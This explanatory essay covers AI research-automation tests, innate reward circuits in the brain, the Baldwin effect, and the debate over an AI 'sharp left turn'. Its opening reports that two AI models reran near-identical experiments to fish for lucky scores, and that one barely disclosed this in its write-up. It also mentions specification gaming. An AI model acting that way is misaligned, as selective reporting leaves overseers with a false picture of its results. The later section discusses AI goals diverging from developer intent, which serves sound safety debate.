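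Each AI model had 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method initially appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After adjusting for time, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%, and most of that seemed to come from older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them.

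The test puts the models at a disadvantage because the testers picked SDPO knowing it had succeeded. Most human teams given the same brief and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not produce anything as good. The result measures how far the models are from a good published idea, not from an average researcher, and it covers only one invention.

AI systems do better when the goal is narrow and easy to measure. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to cut the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU, and the essay credits Fable 5 with the best result so far. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made one piece of code for the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. Experts said the system used a strategy like theirs but carried it out better. The same essay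 contrasts such gains with deeper contributions such as Muon, a training method that people invented in 2024, which cut the time for a small language-model benchmark by 21%.

Epoch's task was also hard for two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, even though their training data probably described a good idea for it, SDPO. Astra rebuilt part of SDPO and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that these models still have trouble carrying out research ideas, as well as thinking of them.

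## Evolution as the designer of reward functions

A small change to a reward function can completely change what a program learns. In *We need a field of reward function design*, Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. If a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing makes it superhuman at Reversi, swapping the two signs would make it superhuman at losing, which amounts to a different game. Rewards take up very little of the code, so a small genome might shape a brain mostly by specifying its rewards.

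Marblestone argued for this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in December 2025. Anyone who builds a learning system has to choose an architecture, a learning rule, the starting weights, and the losses or rewards. He suspects that AI researchers have neglected losses and rewards because they like mathematically simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. He thinks evolution produced many complicated ones, each for a particular part of the brain and stage of development.

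Marblestone first proposed this idea with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016). An obvious difficulty is that people care about things no genome could describe, such as what their colleagues think of them. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone argues that Byrnes has since found a plausible solution.

### The learning and steering subsystems

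Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which he estimates at more than 90% of the brain's volume, consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It starts out much like a network with random weights and becomes useful only through experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are mostly innate. They produce the reflexes an animal needs from birth and send the learning subsystem its rewards and other training signals.

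On this account, people and squirrels learn different things mainly because their steering subsystems differ. Marblestone suggests that beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks, while human babies have an innate tendency to attend to faces and voices. Reproduction would be a poor reward, because an animal rewarded only for reproducing would learn nothing before adulthood. Selection instead favoured rewards for things that usually lead to reproduction, such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

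Some of these signals seem to operate only at a certain age. Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother. Byrnes sketches a mechanism in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. During those hours, an innate detector in the midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like and trains another circuit to recognise that object. The training signal then stops for good, and the gosling gets a reward for staying near the object. The detector is so crude that goslings sometimes imprint on boots and boxes.

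Innate signals can also prepare an animal for later learning. Marblestone's essay describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, in which an infant begins with a detector for one thing making another move. The mover is usually a hand, so the infant learns to recognise hands from these events. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so an infant that can also detect faces can learn to tell where someone is looking, which helps it pay attention to the same things as its parents. The genome would have to supply only the first few detectors.

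### Why reward rules would fit in the genome

Patel pointed out in the interview with Marblestone that a reward function can be a single line of code. A thousand such lines would fill less than 0.1% of the functional DNA. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that it would take thousands of lines to describe the innate reward circuitry, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes or wants. Reward rules can be much shorter than trained weights because they leave out what each animal learns from experience.

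However, a short line can depend on a lot of other code. "If a spider approaches, flinch" is short only if something else already detects spiders. The steering subsystem therefore needs sensory systems of its own, including the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that responds to movement, threats and faces without training. Marblestone agreed with Patel that all this must be complicated and expects much of the brain's share of the genome to go into wiring it. He had no estimate of how many DNA letters that takes.

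Rewards, architectures and learning rules all have short descriptions, so the small size of the genome is also no evidence that rewards were evolution's main contribution.

### From a flinch to the word "spider"

Marblestone's main example is the fear of spiders. It relies on what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, which are circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Byrnes, whose latest account is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. The example has four steps:

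1. Something small and dark moves quickly toward a person. An innate detector in the steering subsystem responds, and the person flinches.
2. The flinch brings a negative reward, so the person learns to avoid situations very like this one.
3. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the cortex. It strengthens the inputs that were active shortly before a flinch and weakens those that were active when no flinch followed.
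4. Some of these inputs come from neurons that represent the idea of a spider, and they are active whether the person sees a spider, reads about one or hears the word. Once these inputs are strong, the word alone activates the predictor, which can then trigger the innate reaction.

A simple predictor shows how this could work. Suppose it has two inputs, one active when the person thinks of spiders and one active when the person is in the kitchen. Both start with a strength of 0, and the prediction is the total strength of the active inputs. The result is 1 if the person flinches and 0 if not. After each event, the strength of every active input changes by half the difference between the result and the prediction.

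| Event | Prediction | Result | "Spider" strength afterwards | "Kitchen" strength afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider runs across the kitchen | 0 | Flinch | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An ordinary evening in the kitchen | 0.5 | No flinch | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A spider runs across the garden path | 0.5 | Flinch | 0.75 | 0.25 |

If a friend in the garden now says "There's a spider on your back", the predictor outputs 0.75, even though the person can't see a spider. The innate detector could never have responded to that sentence, but the predictor can because its inputs include everything the cortex has learned, even a language that didn't exist when the detector evolved.

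By the same rule, every false alarm should weaken the "spider" input until the word has no effect. Byrnes answers that the steering subsystem sometimes treats the prediction itself as the correct result, which leaves no error to learn from. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the nervousness as real and unpleasant, but says an actual spider would be worse.

In *Reward function design*, Byrnes also explains why the predictor has to affect the reward, and not only the person's expectations. He compares a spider that a person can see with one that she can't see but has good reason to believe is nearby. Both are dangerous, but the genome can specify a detector only for the visible one. If only visible spiders brought a negative reward, the person could end it by closing her eyes, and she would soon learn to do that. The predictor stays active when her eyes are closed, so the negative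 reward continues until she believes the spider has gone.

### Desires for things no ancestor ever met

Sutskever raised the underlying problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast a month before Marblestone's interview. He finds it easy to imagine how a genome makes people want food that smells good, because smells are chemicals and the genome can connect the neurons that detect them to the ones that release dopamine. But people also care a lot about their standing with others, which no sensor detects, so the brain has to work it out from many clues. Sutskever said he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution built in such a desire.

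He considered the possibility that the genome specifies a location in the cortex and makes people care about whatever happens there. This could work because most people's brain regions are in about the same places. He rejected it because some children have half of the brain removed and still develop all the usual regions in the half that remains.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, had argued more generally in 2022 that the genome can't directly specify circuits that detect learned concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, he imagines engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, they can't write code that reads how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees. He argues that DNA likewise can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes a person afraid, because each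 person forms the concept during life, probably in no predictable place. He says the same of thoughts about cheating on a partner or about someone's higher status.

Turner accepts that the genome can specify a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive by predictable routes. He put the chance that the genome also has direct access to several interesting kinds of thought at under 4%. He raised that estimate to 8% after talking to the researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3%.

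Byrnes's theory is compatible with most of this. The genome doesn't need to specify where the "spider" neurons are, because the predictor finds them by their correlation with flinching. A reader of Turner's post describes a similar method, "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector picks out a learned concept while it is forming. The reader's main example is imprinting, and a crude detector would be expected to produce mistakes like goslings following boots. Another reader adds that animals regulated hunger, mating and their responses to danger long before they had a cortex, so evolution could connect this new learning system to the older bodily signals.

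This is a plausible answer to Sutskever's question. Marblestone imagines feeling ashamed on a podcast because a famous scientist might hear him describe a theory badly. None of his ancestors knew about podcasts or scientists. But if innate circuits respond to simple signs of friendliness and status, predictors trained on those responses can learn which neurons in the cortex represent important people and their opinions.

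The method works only for concepts that tend to occur together with some innate response. People can't learn to fear death by dying, but the fear could develop from experiences of pain, falling and suffocation. The innate response behind social feelings is much less obvious. Byrnes suggests that seeing someone punched in the stomach activates some of the same neurons as being punched ourselves, so our own "about to cringe" predictor responds weakly. That weak response would give the steering subsystem a sign of what another person feels, which innate rules could then use. A rule for envy might be "if I'm unhappy and someone else is happy, give a negative reward". Byrnes calls that version massively oversimplified, and Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated.

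### What brain cell atlases show

The evidence Marblestone emphasises most is the number of cell types in different parts of the brain. To make a cell atlas, researchers measure which genes are active in millions of individual cells and group cells with similar gene activity into clusters. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei into nearly 5,000 clusters. Cell types were especially varied in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, which contain most of Byrnes's steering subsystem.

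Two other atlases from 2023 show the same pattern. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues found 5,322 clusters among about 4 million cells. The upper part of the mouse brain, which includes the cortex, had far fewer types of neuron than the lower part. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti, Hodge and colleagues) divided more than 3 million human nuclei into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters, again with high diversity in the midbrain and hindbrain.

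Marblestone thinks this is what one would expect if the cortex learns and the steering subsystem doesn't. A brain region that learns can repeat the same few cell types over a large area, because experience changes the connections later. A spider reflex needs particular neurons to connect to each other without any learning. He says those neurons most likely carry distinctive proteins that make them form a synapse when they touch, and having those proteins makes them a separate cell type.

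Specifying wiring by cell type would take up little of the genome. Picking one type out of 5,000 takes about 12.3 bits. If each type connects to 50 others, a full list of connections takes 5,000 × 50 × 12.3 bits, or about 0.4 MB. The genome also has to specify how to make each type, but many types can share most of their genes.

Marblestone's inference assumes that clusters with different gene activity also have different innate connections. The atlases group cells by RNA, so they don't show this. Some clusters may differ mainly in the chemicals they release, and in an adult animal some differences may reflect experience. The number of clusters also depends on how finely researchers divide the cells. Yao and colleagues found that neuron types in the lower brain closely resemble one another, whereas the fewer types in the upper brain differ sharply, so a coarser division would narrow the gap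 in numbers.

A second assumption is that the extra types are related to rewards. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat, swallowing and eye movements, which could require many specialised neurons even in an animal that never learned anything. And a small number of types in the cortex doesn't prove that its wiring is mostly learned, because growing nerve fibres can also follow gradients of gene activity across the tissue. The counts fit several other proposals about as well as they fit Marblestone's.

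Studies of particular circuits are more direct evidence. According to Byrnes, one group of neurons in the hypothalamus becomes active when an animal is undernourished, producing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing growth and fertility. Marblestone's essay cites mouse experiments that found hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and for mating. It also describes the fruit fly's dopamine neurons, which come in about 20 kinds, each connected to a different compartment of the fly's main learning centre. This is roughly what one would expect if many predictors each had their own training signal.

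Songbirds provide evidence that rewards can depend on learned information. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

### Do rewards explain how people learn from so little data?

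Marblestone suggests that innate rewards may be why people need so much less data than language models. Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, disagrees and thinks innate rewards mainly explain what people want. When a reader of *We need a field of reward function design* took him to be saying that people learn to drive in 30 hours because they have better reward functions, Byrnes replied that this was not his position. He thinks people can do things that language models can't, such as founding and running a company, "but not because of their reward functions". He credits the brain's learning algorithm instead, and expects a quite simple reward function to be enough for superhuman AI.

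Rewards can still reduce the amount of experience a learner needs, by changing which experiences it has. Suppose a baby learns a word only when it is looking at the thing an adult is naming. If that happened 2% of the time by chance, and an innate interest in faces and eyes raised it to 20%, the baby would learn the same words in a tenth of the time, though it would learn no more from each example. A language model has less to gain from this, because it trains on text that people wrote to inform each other.

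Evidence from unusual brains also suggests that rewards affect some abilities more than others. Sutskever described a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. He remained articulate and did well on puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks emotions may act as a built-in value function, a running estimate of how well things are going. But the man had grown up with normal emotions, so his case doesn't show whether a child could learn to solve puzzles without them. Byrnes mentions that some psychopaths seem to have almost no desire to be liked, yet many of them are intelligent, so general intelligence probably doesn't depend on that reward.

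Another objection is that the cortex itself differs between species. Patel cited the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who found that primates gain more neurons than rodents as their brains get heavier. Marblestone accepted that the cortex's folding, architecture or neurons may have changed, and that language may have needed new connections between areas for hearing and memory. He leans toward thinking that the mammalian cortex already had the potential, and that new social instincts made a bigger one worth having. A child who can learn from its elders how to make a spear benefits more from extra capacity than one who has to work it out alone.

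This is hard to test with the evidence available. Patel recalled that the brain areas for vision and hearing grew disproportionately in humans compared with other primates, while those for smell did not. He suggested that social rewards had made it more useful to watch and listen to other people. But he got the observation from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who apparently attributed it to a bigger network gaining less from data about smells. The growth pattern fits both explanations.

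### Curiosity and other rewards that AI could use

Curiosity is the innate reward that AI researchers have copied most successfully. Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly when rewards are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must climb several ladders and avoid a rolling skull to reach the first key, and an agent that starts with random moves hardly ever gets that far. A curiosity reward gives the agent extra points for reaching unfamiliar situations. In one simple version, the bonus is β / √N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and β sets the bonus's overall size, so the bonus on the hundredth visit is a tenth of what it was on the first.

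Most video games have too many possible screens to count, so *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict those numbers. The second network predicts poorly on unfamiliar screens, so its error can serve as a curiosity reward. With this reward, the agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, a very hard game, and averaged about 8,000 points, compared with about 4,700 for a typical human player. But it trained on nearly 2 billion frames, about a year of continuous play, so it was still far less data-efficient than a human.

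Curiosity transfers well because it doesn't refer to anything in a particular animal's surroundings. But an agent rewarded whenever it fails to predict what comes next may spend all its time watching television static. Byrnes suspects that a learner also needs some innate interest in particular things, such as people and speech.

Most of the steering subsystem looks much less useful for AI. A system that writes software doesn't need a salt appetite or a reflex for skittering insects, and Marblestone describes such circuits as "bespoke, species-specific, situation-specific crap". The general arrangement might still be worth copying. It uses separate training signals for different parts of a network, applied in a planned order, and predictors that extend simple rules to learned concepts.

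AI developers can sometimes avoid the problem that these predictors solve. Another reader of Byrnes's post points out that companies already train language models with rewards based on written principles, which a second language model interprets. An engineer can write "be honest" because the second model has already learned the concept from text. A genome has no already-trained model to interpret its instructions, so the brain's solution may be more complicated than AI needs.

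The most direct test of Marblestone's proposal would be to train the same network twice, once with a simple loss and once with a staged set of rewards, and compare how much data each version needs to reach the same level of skill. He has so far argued for it mainly from neuroscience.

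## Learning within a lifetime and what passes to the next generation

Innate rewards, wiring and learning rules influence what an animal learns, but nothing it learns goes back into its DNA. Learning still affects evolution, because an animal that learns something useful is likely to leave more offspring. People also pass on knowledge directly, by showing, talking and writing. A dispute about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, as human ones seem to have done, depends partly on how much information these routes carry.

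### The Baldwin effect

Shuvaev and colleagues used the Baldwin effect to explain how learned skills could end up in a genome. In the Baldwin effect, selection favours animals that need to learn less of a behaviour, so the behaviour gradually becomes innate. This requires the behaviour to stay useful for many generations.

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the Baldwin effect in 1896. *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* calls the name a misnomer, because Lloyd Morgan and Osborn had the idea independently in the same year and because the name covers several different effects. According to *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023), Baldwin thought the effect made the inheritance of acquired traits redundant as an explanation.

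Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, suggest archer fish as a possible example of the Baldwin effect. These fish shoot down insects with jets of water, and young ones learn to do this by watching others. Their eyes are adapted to see insects in the air accurately from underwater. That adaptation would have been of little use before the fish hunted this way, so the behaviour presumably came first and the genetic change followed.

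### Hinton and Nowlan's simulation

*The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) recounts that the Baldwin effect stayed on the fringe of biology until 1987, partly because it sounded Lamarckian. That year two computer scientists, Hinton and Nowlan, showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* how it could work without any Lamarckian step. They simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) patterns of connections was useful. A pattern with 19 of the 20 right was no better than one with none right, so selection could not favour partial success.

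Each organism had 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene could fix its connection correctly, fix it wrongly, or leave it learnable. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the other settings. There were 1,000 organisms, and at the start half of all genes were learnable, a quarter correct and a quarter wrong. During its life each organism had up to 1,000 trials. On every trial it set its learnable connections at random, and it stopped if it hit the winning pattern. Its fitness was

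F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000

where i is the trial on which it succeeded, or 1,000 if it never did. An organism that succeeded on trial 200 had a fitness of 16.2, while one that failed had a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms were more likely to become parents. Each offspring took its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other, and inherited none of the settings that either parent had learned.

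An organism with 10 correct genes and 10 learnable ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, and a 62% chance over 1,000 trials. A single wrong gene makes success impossible. Harvey calculated the average fitness of organisms with no wrong genes:

| Learnable genes (the rest correct) | Chance of success per trial | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.29 |
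| 12 | 1 in 4,096 | 3.14 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.87 |
| 8 | 1 in 256 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | No learning needed | 20 |

Without learning, every row except the last would have a fitness of 1. With learning, each extra correct gene shortens the search and raises fitness, so selection can favor each improvement. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to looking for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close. Houghton (2024) explains in *Cooperation as well as learning* that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

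Learning also makes the first success much more likely. Harvey calculates that a random organism in the first generation has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding the winning pattern during its life. An organism that can't learn and has 20 random connections has about a 1 in a million chance.

In Hinton and Nowlan's run, the wrong genes disappeared and the correct ones spread within 50 generations. That took at most 50,000 organisms, far fewer than the million patterns. But the organisms may have made tens of millions of trials, so learning did most of the searching. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial takes an animal much less effort than producing and raising another animal, yet can help evolution almost as much.

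No information passed from the learned settings to the genes. Learning affected only which organisms reproduced, so the Baldwin effect doesn't remove the limits on how many bits selection can add per generation, though it can make useful bits easier to find.

### Why some genes stay learnable

In these simulations, selection left many genes learnable even though a correct gene was slightly better. Hinton and Nowlan explained that an organism with only a few learnable connections finds the right setting almost at once, so going from one learnable gene to none raises average fitness by just 0.2%.

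Harvey found that chance also plays a large part. The first organism to succeed has nearly 20 times the fitness of the others, and typically within ten generations at least half of the gene pool descends from it. Its learnable genes spread along with its correct ones, an effect geneticists call hitch-hiking. By then every organism can learn quickly and selection is weak, so random drift can make a learnable gene universal. In 19 of Harvey's 20 runs, at least one gene had become learnable in every organism after 500 generations. The share of genes still learnable ranged from 6% to 20%, compared with about 45% on Hinton and Nowlan's graph. Harvey couldn't explain the difference.

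This is another reason animals might inherit less knowledge than their genomes have room for. If the young can learn something quickly and safely, there is little selection for being born knowing it.

### How much learning speeds up evolution

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if the winning combination appeared, mating would break it up. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed this was wrong. They ran the simulation 100 times with 1,000 organisms that couldn't learn, and in 14 runs the winning combination took over within 150 generations.

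By their calculation, the winning combination spreads once it appears because the winner leaves about two winning offspring on average. Suppose the winner mates with a random organism and supplies the first part of the offspring's genes. If it supplies 19 genes, the last gene, from the other parent, has a one-half chance of being correct. If it supplies 18, the chance that both remaining genes are correct is one-quarter, and so on. Averaged over all possible crossover points, the chance of a winning offspring is about 1 in 19. But the winner has 20 times the fitness of the others and so mates far more often. The average of two counts the matings in which it is either parent.

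Larger populations find the combination sooner. Santos and colleagues calculated that with about 10,000 organisms, success without learning is almost certain. With 100,000, it takes 28 generations on average, similar to Hinton and Nowlan's result with learning. A hundred thousand organisms per generation did about as well as 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each, so one extra organism was worth about ten trials. Learning is still more efficient if a trial takes seconds and raising an animal takes months or years. The criticism refutes the claim that learning was necessary, but not the claim that it can save a great deal of effort.

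Santos and colleagues also point out that Hinton and Nowlan's settings suited learning unusually well. The average organism had ten learnable genes, which gave 1,024 possible combinations, and was allowed 1,000 trials. With 30 genes and the same number of trials, evolution would take more than 1,000 generations, however large the population.

Learning can even slow genetic change. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which flexible development sped up evolution when fitness fell off very sharply around the best trait, and slowed it when fitness followed an ordinary bell curve. When fitness falls off gradually, selection can already move a population toward the best trait, and flexibility mainly hides the differences between good and bad genes. Morgan and colleagues conclude from earlier research that flexibility tends to make a useful trait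 appear sooner but become innate later.

Biologists are unsure whether the full effect happens often in nature. Santos and colleagues found no clear example in which researchers had shown both the learned behaviour and the later genetic change. For instance, a flexible breeding season helped dark-eyed juncos, a type of songbird, settle in coastal California, but nobody had shown that the new season later became genetic.

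Morgan and colleagues used a similar simulation to ask which traits become innate. Each trait was either fixed by a gene or learnable with some probability of success. Selection most often fixed traits that were hard to learn, important for fitness, or necessary for other traits to work. The researchers then let organisms learn from each other, so that a trait became easier to acquire as more of the population had it. This weakened genetic change and sometimes reversed it, because a gene for a skill offers little advantage to a child who can easily learn that skill from everyone around them.

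The Yandruwandha, an Aboriginal Australian people, soak nardoo seeds, which are otherwise toxic. A child can learn this necessary step from an adult, without having a gene for it or discovering it by being poisoned.

### The sharp left turn

Cultural knowledge is central to a debate about AI that began with a prediction in Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, expects that some AI system will start to perform well far beyond the situations it trained on. It might master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, without being explicitly trained to do the things it does best. At about the same time, the methods that had kept its goals in line with what its developers intended would stop working. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

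Soares's main precedent is human evolution. People reached the Moon without natural selection first weeding out the worst rocket engineers over many generations. Humans surpassed other animals in speed, altitude and carrying capacity very quickly by evolutionary standards. They also invented condoms, which let them satisfy desires that selection had favoured for producing offspring, without having offspring. Soares doesn't assume that an AI would have to redesign itself, since people surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

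Soares mentions the possible objection that culture may explain the human leap, and that an AI which starts with human culture can't get the same boost from it. He doesn't argue against this objection there. Pope (2023) develops it into a full argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

### Pope's argument

Pope compares how much learning happens within lives with how much survives them. His argument has six steps:

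1. Brains learn far more often than genomes change. At two updates a second, which Pope considers a conservative figure, a brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in a 20-year generation. In that time, selection slightly changes the mix of genes once.
2. In other species, death wipes out what each generation has learned. The next generation has to start again with a slightly different genome.
3. Humans pass some of their learning on through culture.
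4. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, that is about 126,000 updates per generation. Culture would then advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.
5. The human leap therefore came from a new way to pass on learning. Brains themselves had improved gradually.
6. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps, delete the result and keep only a small change to the learner. AI training therefore has no comparable gain waiting to be released.

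Pope concludes that the human leap is no evidence for a similar one in AI.

The arithmetic in step 4 has a large margin for error. If only one in 10 million brain updates were passed on, culture would still gain 126 updates per generation for evolution's one. The assumption that a brain update and a generation of selection are comparable units is weaker. On one generous estimate, selection could add 600 bits per generation. If each surviving brain update were worth one useful bit, culture's speed advantage would fall from about 100,000 times to about 200. But Pope counts only one brain, while a whole population contributes to culture. Culture is probably much faster on any reasonable assumptions, but the figure of 100,000 is only an illustration.

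For step 6, Pope points to how developers spend their computing power. When OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's performance from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. He doubts that OpenAI spent more computation in total on tuning the design than on the final run. If most of the computation already goes into one learner that developers keep, they can't suddenly become a billion times more efficient by no longer discarding learners.

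Developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like starting again after a death. Pope replies that little is lost because each model uses much more computation than the last. If each uses five times as much, all the earlier models together used 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter, of the new model's computation, so even perfect reuse of everything they learned would be a modest saving.

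Pope also rejects the part of the analogy about goals. Soares treats modern people as a system that behaved one way in its training environment and differently in a new one. Pope says a modern person is a new brain that learned in the modern world, so ancient and modern people are two separate training runs. Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, doesn't find this reassuring, because if goals depend so heavily on the details of each training run, new models trained on new data with new methods could also end up with goals their developers didn't expect.

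### Why other animals didn't make the same leap

Critics object that step 2 is wrong about animals. Many animals, such as archer fish, use teaching and imitation to pass on what they have learned. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a movement and when it sees another animal make the same one, which suggests that monkeys can learn a lot by watching.

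Pope's arithmetic strengthens this objection. An animal with a five-year generation and the same rate of learning would make about 315 million updates. If it passed on one part in 10 million, that would be about 30 updates per generation, already well ahead of selection by his count. Passing on a little learning is therefore not enough to send a species to the Moon, and something else must have changed in humans.

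Defenders answer that in most of these animal examples, improvements don't accumulate from one generation to the next. A beaver may inherit a pond from its parents, but there is no sign that it studies their dam and improves the design. Imitation passes on what to do but usually not why it works, which makes the behavior hard to improve. This is a good answer, but it changes the argument by making the accumulation of improvements the decisive step. The amount each generation passes on is then only part of the explanation.

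One alternative is that culture crossed a threshold. Suppose each person who learns an idea passes it to 0.9 others on average. After ten rounds, only about a third as many people are learning it, and the idea soon dies out. If each person passes it to 1.1 others, about two and a half times as many are learning it after ten rounds, and it keeps spreading. A small improvement in memory or speech could therefore have a sudden, large effect. Ideas that spread can also compete and combine, which starts a second kind of evolution that runs much faster than genetic evolution.

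It is hard to tell from the human record which account is right. Other changes, such as cooking with fire and cooperation in larger groups, may have mattered as much. Human genes have also been adapting to culture for thousands of generations, so although human children are far better than young chimpanzees at learning from adults, that ability may have evolved after culture became important. Similarly, chihuahuas are smaller and tamer than wolves as a result of domestication, and those differences don't explain why it began.

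The threshold account has different implications for AI from Pope's. It allows gradual improvement in individual systems to abruptly change what a group of them can achieve. AI systems already exchange vast amounts of text, so they may have passed the equivalent threshold, but they may still lack something that makes improvements accumulate.

Byrnes makes this criticism more precise in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He says that progress in science needs people to produce and pass on ideas, to select the good ones, and to keep building on those. Pope's account covers the first of these but leaves out the other two. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data from outside, because they can judge which ideas make sense. A well-functioning scientific community also removes ideas that turn out to be wrong from its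 textbooks, so the next generation starts from a better place.

Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public AI models didn't yet do this to any significant degree. They could detect a mistake during a task but couldn't remove the false belief from their weights. He expects future systems to gain the full combination and thinks the change will probably be more gradual than a single training run.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI development, so he instead imagines a designer, Ev, who built humans 100,000 years ago with sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain. She left them alone and returns today to find ice cream, video games and contraception. These would surprise her even though she designed every drive and no learning was lost along the way. The surprise comes from people's ability to invent new options, which an AI might also have.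 Byrnes accepts that engineers can supervise AI systems much more closely than Ev supervised people.

### Does a known cause make the human case irrelevant?

Pope compares AI developers to car makers who hear that another company's cars sometimes explode. They investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run the company and use land mines as hubcaps. The other car makers can learn nothing useful from the explosions, because they already know not to put land mines on cars.

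Mowshowitz replies that few people apply this standard to other historical comparisons. Every past event has particular causes, and most of them don't apply exactly to the next case. He suggests imagining that civilisation had developed steadily over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximise their genetic fitness throughout. Seeing that should clearly lead us to expect smoother AI progress. He argues that if that history would make a leap seem less likely, the actual history should make one seem more likely.

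Defenders of Pope's argument reply that the strength of the human leap as evidence for a general tendency of powerful learners to leap depends on how likely the human leap would have been without that tendency. Suppose someone initially gives the tendency a 20% chance and believes it would certainly have produced the human leap. The table shows how much the leap should change the 20% estimate.

| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Chance of a general tendency, given the leap |
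|---|---|
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 100% | 20% |

Pope's conclusion that evolution gives no evidence at all holds only in the last row, which requires near certainty that the transmission gap would have caused the leap by itself. The disagreement about animal culture makes that confidence hard to justify. Mowshowitz is therefore right that a known cause doesn't automatically make the case irrelevant, but the more plausible one finds Pope's explanation, the weaker the evidence becomes.

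Pope doesn't rule out very fast progress in AI, since AI systems could speed up AI research or gather new data that makes them more capable. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance. Mowshowitz thinks both look a lot like culture, since people also improve how they teach each other and produce better material to learn from. He argues that many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up research by orders of magnitude. Even if the change took several years, it would be very sudden compared with the rise of industrial civilisation, which took centuries.

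### What one AI model can pass to another

AI training has several ways to pass on learning that animals lack. The simplest is to copy a model's weights, which gives the copy everything the original learned in training, whereas an adult can't copy even one skill to a child. If a leading model's weights take up 10 terabytes, a connection that carries 100 billion bits per second can copy them in about 13 minutes.

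Hinton and Nowlan noted that biology would have trouble doing the same, because an animal putting a learned skill into its genes would have to work backwards from the changes in its brain, through the whole of development, to the DNA that would produce them. That calculation is extremely hard, and such DNA may not exist. Copying a neural network avoids the problem because the developer directly copies the weights, which hold the learning.

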